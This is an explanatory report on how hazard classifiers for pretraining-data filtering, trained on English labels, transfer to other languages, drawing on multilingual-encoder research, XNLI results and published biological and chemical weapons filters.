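# How hazard classifiers trained only on English labels perform in other languages

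## What the classifier does and how it can read a language it has no labels for

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across hundreds of billions of words of text, most of them from the web. A small part of that text could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so some developers screen the text before training. They run a hazard classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for dangerous content, and remove the documents that score too high. This pipeline, which may also use a list of keywords, is called a pretraining filter.

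Hazard classifiers learn from example documents that people or other models have labelled as hazardous or harmless. Most published hazard classifiers were trained only on English labels, but they may have to classify text in many languages. Using a classifier in a language for which it had no labelled examples is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Researchers have measured it mostly on related tasks, such as rating the quality of web text or detecting harmful chatbot prompts, and much less on documents about weapons.

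### A score and a threshold

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic scored every document in a pretraining corpus for content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Their preferred threshold was 0.939. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons. Their classifier scored long documents in chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. This threshold removed about 5% of the text for the last stage of training.

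The two thresholds differ almost ninetyfold, but neither is a mistake, because a threshold has meaning only relative to the scores that one classifier gives to one body of text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ranked documents by score and removed the highest-scoring ones until a fifth of the corpus was gone, instead of setting a threshold in advance.

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier catches at a given threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly removes. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous document scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means one no better than chance.

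A document that slips past a pretraining filter becomes training material, and a model may need few such documents to learn the hazardous knowledge, so a miss can do more harm here than in ordinary text classification, such as spam filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) tested this with a small model and a set of simple stories in English and Spanish. It treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, then let through a growing share of the Spanish stories, as if a classifier had missed them. The model's error on Spanish text dropped quickly when even a few stories got through. The direction of this result is a warning, but its size may not carry over to weapons knowledge, because any Spanish story teaches Spanish, while a hazardous document may teach only its own facts.

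Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous material and flipped their classifier's decisions at random to imitate a worse one. A small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and further rises mattered less and less. A classifier that gets only slightly worse in a new language could therefore filter much less effectively. If anything, the random flips may understate the harm from a language gap, because they scatter the errors over the whole corpus. A classifier that fails in Swahili concentrates its misses in that language, where several documents on the same subject can get through the filter.

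One way to compensate is to lower the threshold. Rathi and Radford did this until recall was very high, which removed much harmless text, and found that larger models could learn most of the harmless material from what remained. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to over-filter so that they would miss few hazardous documents. In a test, their keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Lowering the threshold works as long as it raises recall without removing too much harmless text, and it is unclear whether it does so in a new language.

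### One encoder for many languages

A classifier that works across languages has two parts. The multilingual encoder, a model trained on text in many languages, turns a passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, even when they are in different languages. The classifier head, a much smaller layer, turns the vector into a score. *First Align, then Predict*, a 2021 paper on how the method works, describes the usual order, which is to train the encoder on many languages, train for the task in one language, and then apply the result in another.

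The encoder first cuts text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder with a single vocabulary of 250,000 pieces for 100 languages. Digits, personal names and chemical symbols use the same pieces in almost every language, but most ordinary words do not. Words in a language that the vocabulary covers badly break into many short fragments. Tokenizer fertility measures this fragmentation as the average number of pieces per word of a text, with words counted in the text's own language.

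The training program then hides some of the pieces in a passage and adjusts the encoder until it predicts them well from the rest. To predict the last word of the Swahili sentence *Daktari alimpa mgonjwa dawa* ("The doctor gave the patient medicine") well, the encoder needs some record of what doctors give to patients. Conneau and colleagues did this with separate text in each language, without translations or any marker of which language a passage was in.

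Words with the same meaning tend to end up close together, even though nothing in that procedure specifies that *daktari* and *doctor* mean the same thing. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Science" and the German "Wissenschaft", which are near each other because both have similar relations to words like "logic" and "fact".

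It is less clear why this happens. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, suggested that the shared pieces cause it, because numbers and web addresses must have one position for all languages and pull the words around them into alignment. But *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) reports transfer without a shared vocabulary, and without joint training on all the languages. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) still listed the role of shared vocabulary as a matter of debate. Shared pieces may help, but they cannot be the whole explanation.

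The encoder produces one vector for each piece of the passage, but the head takes a single vector as input. The usual way to get one is to average them all or use the vector of a special marker at the start of the passage. Turki and colleagues fed XLM-RoBERTa's vector of 768 numbers into a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units and an output between 0 and 1. Training such a head requires little besides labels.

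Suppose a developer has several thousand English papers, some labelled hazardous. The encoder turns each paper into a vector, and training adjusts the head until it gives high scores to the vectors of hazardous papers and low scores to those of harmless ones. The head can then give a high score to a Swahili document on one of the same hazardous subjects, provided the encoder puts its vector near those of the English papers on that subject, even though no Swahili documents were used to train the head.

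An encoder trained only on English has no such common space. Pires and colleagues compared English BERT with its multilingual version at finding names of people, places and organisations, training on one language and testing on another across 16 languages. The English model did well only where the two languages shared word pieces, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to near zero where the scripts differed. The multilingual model scored between 40% and 70% even for pairs of languages with almost no word pieces in common.

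The English model could learn the task in Dutch or Spanish when it had labels in that language, but it lacked a way to apply what it learned in one language to another. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed words like *virusi* and *bakteria*, so an English-only hazard classifier would have a few clues there, but almost none in Amharic or Burmese.

The network's architecture does not determine which languages the classifier can read. O'Brien and colleagues built their classifier on ModernBERT, an English encoder. In *MMBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) used the same architecture for a multilingual encoder, changing the vocabulary and training it on text in more than 1,800 languages.

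The amount of text a language contributes does matter. Researchers sort languages into resource tiers by how much text they have online, and low-resource languages have little. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of the Common Crawl web archive, as Swahili does.

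The tiers differ greatly in how much text they have. Conneau and colleagues took English from one release of that archive and every other language from twelve, and still ended up with 300.8 GiB of English and 0.3 GiB of Hausa. They say that training an encoder of this type usually takes at least a few hundred MiB, which is about what they had for Hausa.

The multilingual model can fail even on a well-covered language if the text is in an unfamiliar form. Pires and colleagues tested it on mixed Hindi and English text. It labelled parts of speech with 87% accuracy when the Hindi was in its own script and 50% when the Hindi was in Latin letters.

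### Two ways for the scores to go wrong

The vector carries more than meaning. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, proposed that it is a sum of two parts, one for what the passage says and one for the language it is in, with the second part roughly the same for every passage in that language. Write the vector as *m* + *l*, for meaning and language. The simplest head multiplies the vector by a list of weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

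score = *w*·*m* + *w*·*l* + *b*

When a classifier is trained only on English, *l* is the same for every example. Training therefore doesn't push the weights to ignore *l*, because *b* can offset whatever it adds to the score. If a perfect Swahili translation replaces an English document, *m* stays the same but *l* changes, so the score moves by *w*·(*l*<sub>Swahili</sub> − *l*<sub>English</sub>). The score of every other Swahili document moves by the same amount. This is a threshold shift, which makes the old threshold wrong but leaves the ranking intact.

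The other kind of failure occurs in *m*. If the encoder was trained on too little Swahili to place a virology passage where the English ones lie, the error varies from document to document, and no constant can correct it. The scores of hazardous and harmless documents then overlap more than they did in English. This is loss of separation, and no threshold can restore the English performance.

There is good evidence that a large part of a sentence's vector depends on its language. Pires and colleagues averaged the difference between the vectors of 5,000 English sentences and their German translations, then added that average to each English vector. In most of the encoder's layers, the German sentence nearest to the result was the correct translation more than half the time.

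The language part is still large in recent embeddings, the vectors that a model produces for whole passages. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) used embeddings from language models to measure how far a sentence is from its translations and from unrelated sentences in its own language, across 18 languages. On average, the translations were 85.6% as far away as the unrelated sentences. But only the portion of the language part that lines up with *w* affects the score, so a large language part does not necessarily shift the score much.

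Treating a sentence's vector as the sum of two parts is also an approximation. Libovický and colleagues subtracted each language's average vector, which should remove *l*, but a simple classifier could still identify a sentence's language among 73 languages 85% of the time, down from 96% before the subtraction. Subtracting the average is still a standard baseline, and *SHIFT* (2026) tests it on three multilingual search models.

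An example with invented numbers shows how the two failures differ. In it, the scores of harmless English documents are normally distributed with mean 0 and those of hazardous ones with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. The threshold is 1.355, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the hazardous mean, so 95% of hazardous documents score above it, along with 8.8% of harmless ones. The difference between a random hazardous score and a random harmless one is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

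In the threshold-shift case, both means fall by 1 in Swahili. In the loss-of-separation case, the harmless mean stays at 0 and the hazardous mean falls to 1.5.

| | Threshold | Recall | Hazardous documents missed | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.355 | 95% | 5% | 8.8% | 0.98 |
| Threshold shift, old threshold | 1.355 | 74% | 26% | 0.9% | 0.98 |
| Threshold shift, threshold lowered by 1 | 0.355 | 95% | 5% | 8.8% | 0.98 |
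| Loss of separation, old threshold | 1.355 | 56% | 44% | 8.8% | 0.86 |
| Loss of separation, recall brought back to 95% | −0.145 | 95% | 5% | 56% | 0.86 |

One subtraction fully corrects a threshold shift, but after a loss of separation the developer can get back to 95% recall only by deleting more than half of all harmless Swahili text, which is a lot to remove from a language that has little text.

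Recall figures also understate the damage. When recall falls from 95% to 74%, more than five times as many hazardous documents reach the language model, and at 56% recall almost nine times as many do. An AUROC of 0.86 would be considered respectable in many text-classification papers.

Real classifiers show something close to the threshold shift. Aziz and colleagues found that scores for harmful prompts dropped in low-resource languages but still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Turki and colleagues trained a text-quality classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and ran it on French. On a scale from 0 to 1, 90% of the French scores were below 0.027, but the classifier still separated good French text from poor.

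*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) offers some indirect evidence for loss of separation. Using a 200-language translation model, it measured the difference between the vectors for pairs of concepts, such as fire and water, in 135 languages. These differences matched the cross-language average better in high-resource languages (0.89) than in lower-resource ones (0.80). A classifier head relies on a similar difference, between harmless and hazardous text, but single everyday words in a translation model are quite different from documents on virology.

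A developer with no Swahili labels can detect a threshold shift but not a loss of separation. Almost all web text is harmless, so the share of Swahili documents that the filter removes is close to its false-positive rate. In the example, a threshold shift cuts that share from about 9% to about 1%, which the developer can see by counting removed documents. Ranking documents within each language and removing the same top share from each, a per-language version of Glarou and Jaggi's cut, would correct the shift automatically, provided that Swahili web pages cover roughly the same mix of subjects as English ones. With a loss of separation, the filter still removes about 9% of Swahili text, as it does in English, but it misses 44% of the hazardous documents, and the developer needs labeled Swahili documents to find that out.

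## The standard test of training in English and testing elsewhere

A developer needs labelled text in the new language to measure a loss of separation, and few tasks have labels in more than a handful of languages. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) provides the same labelled examples of natural language inference in 15 languages. It became the usual test of how well a classifier trained on English works in other languages.

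### How the test works

In natural language inference, the classifier gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" implies "You can leave".

The XNLI team took 250 English sentences from each of ten sources, including phone conversations, government documents and a novel. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label, which gave 7,500 pairs. Four other workers then relabelled each pair, and the majority label became the official one. Professional translators translated every pair into 14 other languages, and the translations kept the English labels. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) reports that 2,500 of the pairs are for development and 5,000 for testing.

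Copying the labels is safe only if translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. To check this, two bilingual annotators relabelled 100 pairs each in English and in French. They matched the official label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so translation into French changed few answers. But the team found one Chinese pair in which "upright" became "sitting upright", which contradicts a premise about standing.

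In the 2019 paper that introduced XLM-RoBERTa, Conneau and colleagues added a classifier head to the encoder, trained both on English pairs, and then scored the model on the test pairs in all 15 languages. The score is the share of pairs labeled correctly, and random guessing gives 33%.

The procedure is not entirely zero-shot, because Conneau and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by its accuracy on the development pairs of all 15 languages. They reasoned that real developers often have a few labels for this purpose. A developer with only English weapons labels would have to choose by accuracy on English alone, and might choose a worse version.

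### Accuracy in 15 languages

The table gives results for the large version of XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual BERT, an earlier encoder trained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages. The text column shows how much web text in each language XLM-RoBERTa was trained on.

| Language | Script | Text (GiB) | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 300.8 | 82.1% | 89.1% |
| Spanish | Latin | 53.3 | 74.3% | 85.1% |
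| French | Latin | 56.8 | 73.8% | 84.1% |
| Bulgarian | Cyrillic | 57.5 | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| German | Latin | 66.6 | 71.1% | 83.9% |
| Greek | Greek | 46.9 | 66.4% | 82.9% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 278.0 | 69.0% | 81.2% |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 137.3 | 69.5% | 80.8% |
| Chinese | Chinese (simplified) | 46.9 | 69.3% | 80.2% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 28.0 | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Turkish | Latin | 20.9 | 61.6% | 79.6% |
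| Thai | Thai | 71.7 | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 20.2 | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.6 | 50.4% | 73.9% |
| Urdu | Arabic | 5.7 | 58.0% | 73.8% |

XLM-RoBERTa scores 4 to 5 points lower in Spanish and French than in English, and about 15 points lower in Swahili and Urdu. It makes 2.4 times as many errors in Swahili as in English, but still scores far above chance there without having trained on any labelled Swahili examples.

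Multilingual BERT was much weaker outside the major languages, and researchers were slow to notice because they mostly tested it on those. In *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) found that published tests covered about a third of Multilingual BERT's languages. They tested the model on finding names in text in 99 languages, using labelled data in each. It matched or beat simpler methods in high-resource languages but did much worse than those methods in low-resource ones.

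### Script or amount of text

The Latin script seems to help little. Four of the top five languages in the table use it, but the six Latin-script languages other than English average 81.2%, only 1.6 points more than the eight others, which average 79.6%. Bulgarian and French have different scripts but almost the same amount of text and the same accuracy. Swahili and Urdu also have different scripts and nearly identical scores, and both have very little text.

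Whether a language is European matters more than its script. The six European languages average 83.5%, against 79.2% for the six others that have at least 20 GiB of text. Within each group, the Latin-script languages average only about 1.5 points higher. These averages are rough because there are so few languages, but they suggest that script matters least of the three factors.

The amount of text seems to matter most when there is little of it. Across the 14 languages, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the amount of text is about 0.7. Without Swahili and Urdu it is about 0.3. Russian has nearly five times as much text as Bulgarian and scores almost 3 points lower. (Sizes in GiB flatter Russian, Greek or Thai somewhat, because their letters take two or three bytes each.)

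Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training text but kept the languages and scripts the same. Conneau and colleagues trained two smaller encoders on the same seven languages, one on Wikipedia and one on web text, which is far more plentiful in low-resource languages. They then fine-tuned both on English. The encoder trained on web text was more accurate by 10.4 points in Swahili, 4.6 in Urdu and 1.8 in French. Web text also differs from Wikipedia in kind, so its larger volume may not explain all of the gain.

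Being written in Latin script helps a language little if it is missing from the encoder's training text. For *AmericasNLI*, Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021) had part of XNLI translated into ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, including Quechua, Guaraní and Nahuatl. All ten use Latin letters, and none was among XLM-RoBERTa's training languages. The base-size encoder, fine-tuned on English, averaged 38.5% accuracy on them, barely better than guessing.

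Ebrahimi and colleagues then continued the encoder's training on unlabelled text in each language before fine-tuning it on English. Accuracy in Quechua rose from 37% to 62%, and in Guaraní from 39% to 52%. It did not rise in Bribri, Otomí or Wixarika.

An encoder can do well in languages with unusual scripts if it was trained on text in those languages. *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) tests reading comprehension with four-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. XLM-V, a relative of XLM-RoBERTa with a larger vocabulary, scored 68.0% in Georgian, 66.6% in Kannada and 65.9% in Armenian. Each of these languages has its own script and between 3 and 9 GiB of text in the XLM-RoBERTa corpus. In Kinyarwanda and Ilocano, which use Latin letters but are missing from that corpus, XLM-V scored 39.1% and 38.1%.

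Script matters for languages that the encoder was not trained on. Fujinuma, Boyd-Graber and Kann (2022), in *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual*, trained small encoders on up to ten languages, with about 200 MB of text for each so that volume was not a factor. They then fine-tuned the encoders on English and tested them on languages they had not been trained on. In part-of-speech tagging, a training language with the same script raised accuracy by about 6 points, and one from the same family raised it by 2. Adding Russian to the training languages raised tagging accuracy in Bulgarian by 31 points, but raised accuracy in natural language inference by only 3.7.

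Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2024), in *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?*, found the same division in topic classification across about 200 languages. For languages in a model's training text, the best predictor of accuracy was usually the amount of text in that language. For the rest, it was usually script or language family. When they pooled all the languages, accuracy usually differed most between languages with and without training text.

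In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) trained a small topic classifier on multilingual BERT's vectors in each of 194 languages and tested it in the others. Accuracy averaged 68.3% when multilingual BERT's own training text included both languages, and 36.1% when it included only the language the classifier was trained in. A hazard classifier trained on English labels is in the second situation when its encoder's training text did not include the language it is used in. Finding weapons documents is more like topic classification than natural language inference, because it depends mainly on what a text is about.

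### Scripts missing from the vocabulary

Performance is worst when the model's vocabulary doesn't cover a language's script. Multilingual BERT replaces Amharic words with a marker for "unknown", so the classifier gets almost no information about the text. *UNKs Everywhere* (2020) tested the model on parsing, where the score is the share of words attached to the right word in the sentence. The model scored 7% in Amharic and about 24% in languages that were also missing from its training text but used a familiar script.

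The gap is hard to close afterwards. In *SIB-200* (2023), adding 20,000 word pieces to XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary and continuing its training on African languages raised topic accuracy by more than 18 points in languages that use the N'Ko and Tifinagh scripts. A simple network without pretraining still did better in those languages.

Rewriting the text in Latin letters can lower performance instead of improving it. *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (2020) tested this with Arabic, Japanese and Russian, which multilingual BERT had been pretrained on in their own scripts. The model's performance fell sharply on all three tasks, even though the fine-tuning text was also rewritten in Latin letters.

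By contrast, rewriting text in a shared script helps if it is done before pretraining, so that the encoder learns from it. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) trained new models on seven languages rewritten in Latin letters, and the influence of one language on another increased, mostly for the better. A developer who has already chosen an encoder can't use this method.

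### Why transfer works at all

Transfer can work without a shared vocabulary. In the experiments in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), sharing the network's internal weights mattered most, and shared word pieces and similar subject matter played a minor part. This fits a result from Pires and colleagues, who taught multilingual BERT to label parts of speech in Urdu and got 91% accuracy in Hindi, which has a different script.

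Similar grammar may also help transfer between languages. In the same paper, training on English gave 87% accuracy in Bulgarian but 49% in Japanese, where the verb comes last. Accuracy averaged 82% when the training and test languages both used English word order, and 67% when the training language did but the test language put the verb last.

Those results come from a grammar task, though. Blaschke and colleagues found that similar syntax was the best predictor for tagging and parsing but not for topic classification. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) tested models on word meanings and found that a language's share of the pretraining text predicted accuracy better than its syntactic similarity, which was closely tied to the amount of text. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) similarly concludes from the literature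 that language relatedness is an inconsistent guide to transfer and that the similarity of the model's internal vectors is a better one. Grammar is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a hazard classifier.

The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. A review, *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023), identified two crucial properties of the training text: its size in the target language, and whether the texts in different languages come from comparable sources. This could be a particular problem for weapons content, because an encoder may have been trained on plenty of Swahili news but very little Swahili microbiology, and its general accuracy in Swahili would not show that gap.

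In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (August 2026) asked whether an encoder needs to learn languages together. They used language models each trained on a single language, with separate vocabularies and weights. They gave pairs of models translations of the same sentences and compared the patterns of similarity among the resulting vectors, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. The average across 36 language pairs was 0.78, and it fell to 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that the two models no longer received matching translations. English paired with Swahili gave similar results. The patterns matched more closely when the models had more training text and when the languages were related.

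Even when two models have similar patterns, a classifier can't be moved directly from one to the other, because each model has its own coordinates. When Zhou and colleagues looked for a sentence's translation by taking the nearest vector in the other model, they found it 0.2% of the time. After they fitted a single rotation on a few thousand translated sentences, they found it 89% of the time. The rotation also transferred factual information. When they inserted the English model's rotated vector for a country into the German model, the German model's prediction shifted towards that country's capital in 85% of cases.

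Much of the common structure therefore seems to come from what people write about, and training the languages together puts them in the same coordinates. A head trained on English vectors needs those shared coordinates to work in other languages. In principle, a developer could fit a rotation between an English encoder and a Swahili one, but Zhou and colleagues tested rotations only on high-resource languages and did not try to transfer a classifier.

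### A newer encoder with many more languages

XLM-RoBERTa, released in 2019, remained the standard choice for years. mmBERT, which Marone and colleagues released in 2025, covers 1,833 languages, or 1,895 combinations of language and script. It was trained on about 3 trillion word pieces in three stages. The first stage used computer code and text in 60 languages, and 34.5% of it was English. The second used 110 languages. The third added all the remaining languages but used only about 100 billion word pieces, and English made up 10% of the mix with the most languages. The idea was that an encoder already trained on Icelandic needs little text to learn Faroese.

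The gain on XNLI was small. Marone and colleagues measured an average of 77.1%, against 74.6% for the base-size XLM-RoBERTa. Even that may be generous. On the ten languages for which both papers give results, mmBERT averages 77.7%, and so does the base-size XLM-RoBERTa in the 2019 paper. The order of the languages is familiar too:

- English: 85.9%
- Spanish, French and German: 80% to 81%
- Chinese and Russian: 77% to 78%
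- Arabic and Turkish: 74% to 75%
- Hindi: 71.1%

The gain was much larger for languages that the earlier encoders had left out. Marone and colleagues trained mmBERT to answer questions in English and tested it in Faroese and Tigrinya, which were added only in the third stage of its training. They compared it with a version whose third stage covered only 110 languages, without these two, and scored both by how much their answers overlapped with the correct ones. Adding the two languages raised the score by 15.4 points in Faroese, to about 75 out of 100, and by 12.1 points in Tigrinya, to only about 30. Faroese uses Latin letters and has close relatives with plenty of text, while Tigrinya uses the same script as Amharic. mmBERT may therefore perform poorly even in a language it was trained on.

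### Rare and long documents

The 15-point drop in Swahili could come from a threshold shift, a loss of separation or both. The XNLI classifier picks whichever of the three labels scores highest, so either fault lowers its accuracy, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Accuracy also depends on how common each class is. Each XNLI label applies to about a third of the pairs, whereas hazardous documents are very rare. Suppose a filter has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. On a test set that is half hazardous, its accuracy is 90%. In a million web documents of which 100 are hazardous, the same filter catches 90 of them and removes 99,990 harmless ones. If the false-positive rate is a few percentage points higher in one language, accuracy on a benchmark like XNLI would barely change, but the filter would remove tens of thousands more harmless documents from every million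 in that language.

The test pairs are also translations from English, so they have the same subjects and phrasing in every language. Conneau and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that XNLI misses cultural differences for this reason. Someone writing about a disease in Swahili may use local names and examples that no English training document contains.

Finally, XNLI's sentences are short. An average English premise has about 22 words and a hypothesis 11, while a web document can have thousands. XLM-RoBERTa reads at most 512 word pieces at a time, so a filter has to cut long documents into chunks, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Suppose the filter removes a document when any one chunk scores too high. If 1% of harmless chunks do, and the errors are independent, a harmless document of 20 chunks has an 18% chance of removal. At 2% the chance is 33%. The same document also makes more chunks in a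 language whose words break into more pieces. mmBERT reads up to 8,192 pieces at once, which avoids most of the cutting, but its XNLI scores come from the same short sentences.

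## Published filters for weapons-related documents and the languages they cover

There seems to be no multilingual test like XNLI for weapons-related documents, so readers have to work out which languages a published filter covers from how it was built. Three accounts give enough detail to try this, though one is about medicine.

### A keyword list and an English classifier

O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) built a two-stage filter. They started with 15,231 biology papers that experts had selected as close to biological threats. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms from the papers that rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked each term a second time. After the researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, 6,178 remained. Documents containing at least two of these terms go on to the second stage, and the rest stay in the training text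 without further checks.

The second stage is a version of ModernBERT-Large fine-tuned on 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous. The expert-labelled documents were nearly all scientific papers, so the classifier might have missed the same knowledge in another form. To prevent this, a smaller language model rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles, and Llama labelled almost 60,000 web pages to add to the training data. Translation would also have varied the form of the papers, but the rewrites did not include it.

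The main training corpus had 409.9 million documents. The filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training the language model, even with both stages applied to all of the training text, and about half of that went to generating the extra examples. It needed so little computation because the classifier read only the 8.42% of documents in the main corpus that contained two keywords.

To measure the filter's effect, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and tested them on the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote its four-choice questions, which cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect much knowledge. The team therefore set aside 405 questions that three other models could answer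 from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, plus the classifier in the last stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 868 questions without shortcuts | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
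| General knowledge, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering with the keyword list alone reduced the model's accuracy to chance on the hardest version of the test, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The classifier mainly kept harmless documents that the keyword list would have removed.

These results are for English. O'Brien and colleagues describe DCLM, their main corpus, as an English-language web corpus, and ModernBERT is an English encoder. They don't state the language of the PubMed papers used for the labels and keywords. They list the "massively multilingual nature of internet text" among the things that make curation hard, but an English corpus offers little chance to measure that difficulty.

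### A Spanish document in a two-stage filter

The keyword stage is the one most likely to miss a document in another language. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms from their list. By a rough count, a quarter of them are species names, gene symbols, strain codes or product names, such as "aedes albopictus" and "s100a8", which a Spanish author would write the same way. The rest are English. A Spanish text has *evolución viral* where the list has "viral evolution", and *microcefalia* where it has "microcephaly". Even "coronaviruses" fails to match, because the Spanish plural is *coronavirus*.

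Spanish journal articles may still reach the classifier, since many have an English abstract and references with English titles. Lecture notes and forum posts usually have neither. Russian and Arabic authors also write some of the names in their own script, which leaves even fewer matches.

If the document has fewer than two matches, the classifier never scores it. The recall of the whole filter is therefore a product:

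total recall = (share of hazardous documents that the keywords flag) × (share of those that the classifier catches)

In the table below, only the 98% is a measurement, from the team's own test sets. The other figures are invented.

| | Keywords | Classifier | Whole filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| New language | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| New language, perfect classifier | 20% | 100% | 20% |
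| New language, twice as many keyword matches | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| New language, no keyword stage, weaker classifier | – | 70% | 70% |

If the keyword stage has 20% recall, perfecting the classifier raises overall recall from 18% to 20%. Removing the keywords raises it to 70%, even if the classifier then does much worse because it has to judge every document. With the keywords in place, the classifier receives only documents that already contain some English terms or Latin names. Those terms help the classifier too, so its recall on these documents may be higher than in the language as a whole, but overall recall still can't exceed 20%.

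Lowering the classifier's threshold would not catch documents that the keywords never send to it. For documents that do reach the classifier, the threshold of 0.0105 already leaves a lot of room for scores to fall in a new language. The filter would still remove a document whose score dropped from 0.9 to 0.05 because of its language. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.5, which cut the share of documents removed in the last stage of training from 5.0% to 2.0%.

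A developer can check the keyword stage without labels by measuring the share of documents in each language that reaches the classifier. That share was 8.42% in the English corpus. If it were 0.5% in Swahili, differences in subject matter probably wouldn't explain the whole gap.

Translating the keyword list is the obvious fix, though many languages would need several forms of each term. Alternatively, a multilingual classifier could check every non-English document without a keyword step. The published computation figures suggest that this is practical. Running the classifier on the 8.42% of documents that were flagged took about 0.22% of the computation used for training, so running it on all documents would take about 2.6% if flagged documents are of average length. If one document in twenty is not in English, running it on only those would take about 0.13%. A multilingual encoder of the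 same size would need somewhat more computation for languages whose words split into many tokens.

### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

Chen and colleagues compared six methods of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, they fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples. In two others, they gave a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written rules about what counts as harmful and asked it to flag violations. The fourth tested whether a document was easier to predict for a model trained on harmful text than for an ordinary one. The fifth was a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. The sixth, which used the least compute, matched documents against a list of dangerous names.

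The filters were tested on generated documents because no labelled ones were available. Claude's answers to ordinary biology and chemistry questions served as the harmless examples, and answers to WMDP questions from a version of Claude that does not refuse requests served as the harmful ones. Claude with written rules reached an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model reached 0.94. The small model was used to scan a whole pretraining corpus because running Claude over it was too expensive.

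The ranking did not hold on real text. When Chen and colleagues added Claude as a second step after the small classifier, the language model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suggest the generated documents differed from real ones. An F1 of 0.94 on generated answers is therefore weak evidence of performance on real web pages in any language.

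Filtering with the small classifier alone, at a threshold of 0.939, reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. On the full set of biology questions, the keyword filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed almost half of the margin above chance, but the two teams used different models, training text and questions.

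Chen and colleagues do not state which languages their labels, small model and corpus cover. They refer to an earlier paper on protecting chatbots for details of how they trained the classifier. Their account therefore does not show whether the filter works in languages other than English.

The researchers read samples of the documents that the filter flagged and found that these contained the kind of content they wanted to remove. This checks for false positives, but it can't reveal documents that the filter missed, such as any in Russian.

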